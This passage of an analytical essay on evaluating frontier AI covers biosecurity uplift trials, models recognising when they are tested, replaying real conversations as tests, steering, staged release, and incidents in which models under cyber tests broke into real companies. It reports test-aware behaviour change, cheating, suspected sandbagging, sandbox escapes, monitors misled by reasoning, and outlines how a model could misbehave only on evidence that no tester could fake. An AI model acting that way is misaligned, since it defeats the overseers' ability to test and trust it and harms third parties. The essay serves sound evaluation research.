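Later evidence suggests that the AI models' advice was also to blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at one core task that begins with choosing materials, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed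 the task, so it looked as though most had failed in the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). Some of the other 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is the most favourable reading. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

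The reassuring result may hold for years if the main barrier is beginners' clumsiness in the laboratory, but if the main barrier is bad advice, the result holds only until the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience in the laboratory was always a weak defence. Only a new trial can show whether beginners would carry out better advice correctly.

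Another, simpler reason for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results is that an expert writes each benchmark question and includes the relevant facts. A novice could paste such a question into a chatbot and get a fair answer, but in the laboratory the novice has to work out what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than newer models do. That weakness would not have shown up on benchmarks with expertly worded questions.

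### What the controls cost

Some of Active Site's precautions did not make its trial less realistic. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers. Participants submitted samples under codes, and two couriers shuffled the two groups' samples together before the assessors saw them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial had ended, but before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't have done it to favour either group.

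Other choices made the comparison cleaner but less like real misuse:

| Choice | What it did for the comparison | How real misuse may differ |
|---|---|---|
| No email or messaging, and read-only access to forums | Kept out help from other people | Someone can ask strangers or experts |
| Access only during sessions, with no homework | Gave everyone the same time and tools | Someone can work for as long as it takes |
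| Beginners, mostly students | Made the groups similar | Someone may have training and a strong motive |
| Equipment and materials supplied | Kept failures to obtain them out of the results | Someone has to obtain them |
| Safety classifiers off | Stopped them from hiding what the models could do | Someone may have to get past them |

Supplying the materials and removing the classifiers made success easier than it would be in reality, while the limits on time and outside help made it harder.

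Critics of the ban on communication point out that an attacker would post questions on forums and email experts with a cover story. These critics would let both groups use every ordinary tool and give AI to only one. The comparison would be fair in principle, but a stranger on a forum may paste in a chatbot's reply, which would give the control group AI help too.

A deeper objection is that beginners are the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one step can probably get more out of a model, and sooner, so by the time a trial shows that beginners benefit, the danger from trained people may have existed for years. Some past attackers had advanced degrees. The usual reply is that there are vastly more beginners, so even a small gain among them could matter more. Settling this requires a trial of trained people, which is harder to run because they differ so much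 from one another. One solution is to give each participant two matched tasks, one with AI and one without. Righetti agrees that Active Site tested only one kind of threat and wants pilot studies with experts to begin now.

An attacker's motivation is also difficult to reproduce in a trial. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, which is unlikely to produce the determination of a terrorist. Larger rewards for success would help, but they would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

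### Models that change and control groups that use AI

People who run these trials face similar problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had conducted human uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about the studies that companies run internally.

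An AI model, unlike a drug, may change during a trial. One interviewee had planned a study around models that could run code and install software, but found that they refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches some participants before others, the comparison is in doubt. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison may still be fair, but the trial measures a changing product. In Active Site's trial, GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result is about the best AI available that summer rather than any single model.

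Participants also know whether they have AI, because no placebo for a chatbot exists. People who expect it to help may try harder, or trust it too much. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat these effects as an error to remove or as a normal part of using AI. For a decision about deployment, the second view seems right, since real users have expectations too. But a difference between the groups then reflects participants' expectations as well as the model's ability.

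Control groups that use AI anyway do the most damage, and one interviewee expected much more of this cheating than in drug trials, where people who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it. If AI helps every user by the same amount, then:

measured difference = true effect × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

Suppose AI raises the success rate by ten points and everybody in the AI group uses it. If 40% of the control group also uses it, the trial will show a gain of only six points. Underestimating the gain is a cautious error in a study of whether AI helps students learn, but it makes a dangerous model look safer when the study tests whether AI helps people do harm.

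Active Site kept this problem small by blocking AI tools on the study's devices and network. In a final survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, which would shrink a ten-point effect by half a point at most, though some use may have gone unreported. A study that lasts for months in a real school or office can't block AI tools this thoroughly, and participants who work together also share what they have learned. Longer and more natural studies therefore tend to have more contamination.

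The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in Turkish schools in which researchers gave some of 193 teachers a customised AI assistant for ten weeks. The rest taught as usual and could use other AI tools. Students whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated, and their average achievement didn't change. This is the right comparison for a school deciding whether to buy the assistant, because its teachers would have other AI tools anyway. Schwartz and Lellouch call this kind of trial pragmatic. The trial can't show what teaching would be like without AI.

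Low use in the AI group weakens a trial in the same way. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 students and 30 instructors, in which some classes were offered an AI tutor. Final grades were lower in those classes. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the trial, puts the drop at 2.9 points out of 100 across all courses and adds that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, they must have lost an average of about 20 points, which is hard to believe. The drop may be partly chance, since it wasn't significant at the usual 5% level, or the offer may have changed how instructors or other students behaved.

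Better study practices can fix some of the problems with human trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines. It recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study, monitoring whether participants stick to their assigned tools, and stating in advance which people, tasks and AI systems the result should apply to. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an amnesty at the end of a study so that participants can admit to breaking the rules.

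The guidelines less helpfully recommend claiming a new causal effect only if it is significant at the 0.5% level instead of the usual 5%. This makes a real uplift easier to miss. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect would take about 70% more participants, and Active Site already had too few.

### Can trials keep up with releases?

Righetti reports that companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, but a careful trial takes many weeks even after planning. The last Active Site session was in August 2025, and the paper didn't come out until February 2026.

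Finding people who can organise such a trial is harder than finding the money. This one took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's figures for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the virology troubleshooting test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

Righetti therefore proposes to keep testing every new model with benchmarks and to run a large trial about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using a few big trials to find out where AI helps people, then building cheap tests of those points. Both plans make sense, but the trials would have to be more precise than Active Site's. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is too wide to show whether a higher benchmark score means more danger. Easier core tasks, or a main outcome based on intermediate steps,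 would probably help more than recruiting a few dozen extra people.

As far as the published record shows, the schedule has not started. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still reanalysing the 2025 trial, and no repeat with newer models seems to have appeared.

Righetti acknowledges that the proposal also lets a company release a model before the next trial only if it can still tighten the safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A model that runs on the company's own servers can meet these conditions, particularly if the company releases it in stages. An open-weight model can't, because people who have downloaded it can keep using it whatever the next trial shows.

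## Does a realistic test still work if the model recognises it?

People in an uplift trial know they are in one. AI models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues warn that it could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

Evaluation awareness is a different problem from an unrealistic test. If a refusal test contains only short requests, the model still answers them as it would answer short requests from real users, and the evaluator can add longer ones. But a model that recognises a test may answer the same request differently because it comes from a tester, much as Volkswagen's cars changed how they ran when they detected a laboratory emissions test. Running more trials doesn't remove this error, since every extra trial is also a test.

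*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure awareness is to ask the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. A monitoring program also searched the reasoning that the model had written while it worked, looking for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

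| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming in its reasoning | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

(Scheming tests look for a model secretly pursuing its own aims, reward-hacking tests for cheating to get a good score. SWE-Bench is a public set of programming tasks.)

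The rows differ so much because a model that can recognise a test when asked may work without ever considering whether it is being tested, or may consider this without writing it down. Most of the clues that revealed the tests were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most false alarms in real use came from people trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork.

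Checking a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test also requires a rule for what counts as recognition. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even a hedged "this might be a test", but scores confident recognition higher. Two studies could report very different recognition rates for the same model if only one of them counted hedged statements.

Researchers look at a model's internal activity to detect awareness that it doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real-use prompt, the probe ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that the internal signal persisted when the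 researchers rewrote the prompts, which suggests that probes detect more than the layout of tests. It argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured.

Anthropic now combines internal probing with a judge. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. A LessWrong post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), gives the share of transcripts that reached 6, taken from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model:

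| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

OpenAI's models show the same tendency. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 43% and the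 41.1% come from different tests and methods, so they don't show that the two companies' models are equally aware.

### Does awareness make models behave better?

A realistic test sometimes still works if the model recognises it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they deleted the passages about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages from other transcripts.

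Another LessWrong post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), describes a simpler experiment that needs no access to the model's reasoning. The task offered an obvious chance to cheat, and one of the two conditions added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work and used a single environment. The models may also have suspected a test in some runs without the line, which would make the measured effect too small.

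But awareness can also make a model look worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real sessions.

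Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection, presumably because they treated the warning as a planted instruction and ignored it. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help compare models even though its absolute scores were wrong.

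For tests of dangerous abilities, the worry is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Zvi suspects sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. Sandbagging is possible, but different tests often disagree for more ordinary reasons, as the agent benchmarks did.

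Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

This makes it risky to credit or dismiss an improvement on the strength of an awareness score alone. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside in 21% of scenarios, as Help Net Security reports. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A sceptic could say that Mythos 5.2 had simply become better at spotting tests. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 and roughly a sixth of its escape rate, so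 awareness doesn't look like the main explanation. (The comparison is loose, because the awareness scores come from a different set of scenarios.)

cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how far awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a reader needs exactly those two facts to correct a score.

### A failure rate under partial awareness

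Suppose a model fails on 5% of tasks when it takes them for real and on 1% when it thinks it is in a test. Let a be the share of runs in which it thinks so. Then:

failure rate = a × 1% + (1 − a) × 5%

If the model is suspicious in 40% of test runs but only 5% of real uses, the evaluator measures a rate of 3.4%, while the rate after release is 4.8%.

If the next model has the same failure rates as the first, both when suspicious and when not, but is suspicious in 90% of tests, the measured rate drops to 1.4%. This looks like a large gain in safety, but the rate in real use is still 4.8%. If suspicion instead raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the first model fails 2.6% of the time in tests and 1.2% in real use, so the evaluator overestimates the danger.

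The arithmetic is the same as reweighting by kinds of use, with the model's belief as the category, but nobody can observe that belief directly. An evaluator might throw out every run in which the model mentions a test, but if the monitor catches only half of the runs in which the model suspects one, the remaining runs give 4.0% instead of 5%. The remaining runs may also have the blandest scenarios, because an obvious temptation is more likely to make the model suspicious.

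Few usable runs also remain when a model often suspects it is being tested. If it suspects a test in 950 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that perfectly identifies those runs still leaves only 50 to analyse. Finding no failures in 50 runs rules out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Making scenarios more realistic

The most direct remedy is to remove the cues that let the model recognise the test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI turned failures by one of its long-running agents into tests, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is better evidence that a test works than a low awareness score, because it compares test results with the behaviour the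 developer wanted to predict.

A more lifelike test costs more to build, and it becomes less convincing as models improve. OpenAI says an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, because stronger models notice inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that look planted.

Larger models seem to use different clues to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models relied mostly on surface patterns, while those approaching 12 billion parameters, still small by current standards, reasoned more about the situation and recognised more benchmarks from memory. An implausible plot, such as a company leaving an unsupervised agent with evidence of a crime, is much harder for an evaluator to fix than a telltale file name.

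### Replaying real conversations

Real users write more convincing prompts than evaluators do. In December 2025, OpenAI described production evaluations, a method that reuses users' conversations. Williams and colleagues developed it further in 2026 and called it deployment simulation.

Researchers remove identifying details from recent conversations, pick user messages at random, and delete everything after each one. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders then estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and after release the developer runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

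GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of conversations from real use as evaluations. The clues in the reasoning were also about as rare in the replays as in real use. This was the easiest case, though, because the replayed conversations had originally been with GPT-5.2 itself. A new model has to continue a conversation whose earlier replies another model wrote, which could help it recognise the test.

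When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But on the main registered test for GPT-5.4, replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

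Replays have several limitations that invented scenarios can avoid. They contain only what users asked of an older model, so they may miss uses that a more capable model attracts. They will also usually miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, for example, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Only the developer has the conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

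Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so there is no recorded result to return. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the missing results. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4-based judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

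OpenAI has since used replays on GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, across more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra may recognise a simulation that GPT-5.4 did not, and OpenAI accepts that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a replay as well as an invented scenario.

### Keeping tests out of the training data

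Models learn about safety tests partly from training data that describes them, so *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists limiting this material as one possible remedy. The advantage is that the developer releases the same model it tested. But a model that knows nothing about AI evaluation would be worse at helping people with it, and a developer who has already trained a model can't easily remove the knowledge.

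There is little evidence about how well filtering works, and some reason to expect leaks. When Anthropic ran BrowseComp, a benchmark of information that is hard to find on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Filtering the training data also does not stop a model from finding answers online during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that benchmark answers reach the public web through academic papers, blog posts and software repositories, where a model with a search tool can find them.

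Models may also develop the idea of a test on their own. OpenAI's research on metagaming found that reasoning about tests increased during training meant to improve the model's abilities. This training rewards the model for passing graded tasks, so it very likely teaches the model something about graders.

### Switching off the internal signal

If researchers can find the internal signal that a model is aware of being tested, they can try to suppress it with a form of activation steering. They compare the model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests with its activity on prompts that don't, and take the difference as a direction. They then push the activity in the opposite direction while the model works on a task.

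*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Hua and colleagues, who checked steering on a case with a known answer. They trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. When they steered it, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Nobody can check a naturally trained model this way, because the right answer is unknown. Steering also doesn't always work. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reports that combining steering with prompt edits changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had strongly aroused suspicion.

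Anthropic has used steering on its own models since 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, but that the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected a harmless explanation, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is right, the model may be reminded of them less often in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering made that model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

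Suppressing a model's internal signals of test recognition improves experimental control, because the evaluator can run the same scenario twice and change only those signals. But the evaluator is then testing an altered model that nobody will release. One of the signals suppressed in Sonnet 4.5 represented "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it may also make the model easier to fool with a fraudulent email or a dishonest cover story, so the model might cooperate more with misuse because it is more gullible, rather than because it is less likely to recognise the test. Steering with equal force in random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in any direction, but not whether the rest comes from less suspicion of testers or less suspicion of criminals.

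The steered result is most useful as a warning. If behaviour gets much worse under steering, the developer should distrust the original score. If it stays the same, either awareness didn't matter or the steering failed to suppress it. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check, since it requires access to the model's internals.

### A test has to be safe to fail

Some alignment researchers think that no amount of realism can solve the problem completely. They argue that an evaluator who doesn't yet trust a model must make sure it can't do serious damage during the test, while a useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. So in at least some deployments a harmful action would work, and this difference from every responsible test matters to a model with harmful aims.

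A model that misbehaves only outside tests wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly, because it could behave well until it saw evidence that no tester could have faked. For example, replays of last month's conversations can't contain verifiable news of the model's release and what happened afterwards, so a model that waited for such news before misbehaving would pass every replay.

The table shows how accurately GPT-5.2 told tests from real use. If a model could do this as accurately while it worked, and misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real, it would misbehave in about one of the 10,000 scheming tests but could do so in about 95% of real use.

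The same difficulty affects measurements of awareness. To find out whether a model can tell tests from dangerous deployments, an evaluator needs examples of both, but has only tests before release. A simulated deployment doesn't provide the missing examples, because it also has to be safe. Williams and colleagues face a version of this problem with agents, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems would make the simulation accurate but could cause the harm they want to predict.

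One reply is that a model may have a cue that it is being tested and not act on it. Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often when a line in the prompt told it about the benchmark. Models have also mistaken real systems for simulations, which is dangerous but suggests that they can't reliably tell the two apart. Fable 5.2 responded much more strongly to the same line, which is a reason not to rely on this reply for long.

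A better reply is that many failures don't depend on whether the model can tell a test from real use. OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts because it misread a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. This kind of misreading doesn't depend on the stakes being real, and neither do invented facts or most jailbreaks, where the harmful intention is the user's. Realistic scenarios and replays can give good estimates of such failures, and the safe-to-dangerous argument does little to weaken those estimates.

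The argument applies to deliberate misbehaviour by a capable model, and its strength depends on how capable the model is. Evaluators can give skilled people the same information as the model and ask them to look for differences between the test and real use. If they find none, a model of roughly human ability will probably struggle to find any too. But people may have missed some cues, so their failure gives no assurance about a model that is much better than they are at noticing them. For a model like that, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good intentions, however many tests it passes.

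## What can live systems and staged release show, and at what risk?

A test must be safe for the model to fail, so it can't fully show what the model does when its actions have real consequences. Developers learn that from real use, which they can expand gradually. This evidence is harder to interpret than a laboratory result, and developers get it only after someone has decided to release the model.

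### Staged access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic did not want to release its model Claude Mythos Preview generally without better safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a limited release instead. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

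The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% of those checked deserved the rating. Anthropic applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate is sound only if the 1,752 resemble the rest.

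This is good evidence of ability, because the flaws were in real software and nobody had written down the answers in advance. The comparisons with older models are weaker evidence. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the code was different, and people may search harder with a celebrated new tool. Testing both models on the same code with the same budget would help show how much of the difference was due to the model.

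The choice of users limits the evidence further. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June. It chose them because it would be catastrophic if an attacker compromised their software, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This is a sensible way to protect the public, but companies defending their own code have little reason to attack anyone else's. A year without misuse among them would be almost no evidence about misuse by the public.

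Later versions have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations, while Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards for wider release. If misuse were rarer with one of them, either the vetting or the safeguards could be the reason.

None of this evidence could inform the first decision, whether to give the model to about 50 organisations at all. Publication takes even longer, because security researchers usually withhold details of a flaw for up to 90 days so that others can fix it.

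### Comparing groups during a rollout

A developer can randomly choose which users get a new model and which keep the old one, then compare how often each group's sessions lead to serious harm. Like a pragmatic drug trial, this measures the effect of switching models under ordinary conditions.

Detecting a difference in how often two models cause a rare harm takes a great many sessions. If the old model causes serious harm in one session out of 100,000 and the new model in two out of 100,000, the developer needs about 2.35 million sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then the new model will have caused about 47 serious harms. Checking the results every day would usually let the developer stop earlier, but the developer would have to account for the extra chances of a false alarm.

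The comparison is also misleading if the developer counts harm only among users. Someone who runs a scam with the new model may defraud people who have the old model or no model. The developer therefore has to trace each harm to the session that caused it, which is often impossible. As in Kenya, a small rollout also may not provoke the reaction that a full release would.

A gradual rollout can help a developer decide whether to go from 5% of users to everyone. It can't justify exposing the first 5%.

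### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can cover every user and pick up kinds of misuse that no tester imagined. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. The report covers real offenders, but only those Anthropic caught, so if the next report has twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. A developer can estimate how much misuse its monitor misses by planting known cases in the traffic and counting how many the monitor finds.

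Slow-moving harm is harder to catch. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that risk can build over many sessions that each look harmless. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, but some vetted security customers can for now keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores none. Monitoring may therefore be weakest for some of the users with the fewest restrictions.

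A monitor can also fail when it has all the evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the log of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

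### Tests that reached real companies

That attack was one of four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests. The testing firm Irregular had built all the test environments involved. Each test gave a model a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Four models reached real outside systems, in seven runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours:

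- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped once it concluded that the system was real.
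- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

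Anthropic changed its mind partly because its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the logs, altering the evidence each time. This gave them some of the experimental control that the original events lacked. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped during the incident, carried on attacking in most of its reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now blames both reasoning biased towards finishing the task and a reckless willingness to cause harm along the way.

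Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company's systems during a test. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three organisations' systems during a test by Irregular in May, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

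Google said Gemini stopped in all three break-ins and had "acted appropriately". Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) mentions critics who called the break-ins a serious failure of containment. The critics have the better case, because Gemini stopped only after it had broken in.

Irregular says the same issue affected several laboratories, so the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google aren't independent evidence of how often test environments let models reach real systems. They are better evidence about the models, since three companies' models attacked real targets when they had an instruction to attack and could reach those targets.

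The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that gets early access to some models, deliberately made one of its tests more realistic by giving Mythos 5 live internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions during the test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What incident reports leave out

The public learned of these incidents late, and often by chance:

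| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 9 September | A second search of Anthropic's logs |
| Three other Claude models | From April | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident |
| Gemini | May | 18 September | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Google decided that the Gemini incident didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage. OpenAI didn't disclose that agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until journalists revealed it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The number of reported incidents therefore depends on how hard companies look and what they choose to publish. Victims can't be relied on to report the rest, since neither of the two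 organisations Anthropic had reached by its July report had noticed the intrusion.

Reports are also hard to count. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property.

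Even a careful search can count failures without showing how many runs could have failed, and a failure rate needs both numbers. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may have had no open connection, so this figure doesn't give the chance that a model with one will attack somebody. A later scan of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

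The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Such rules would make the record more complete, but a report still can't prevent the incident it describes.

### A score from outside the test

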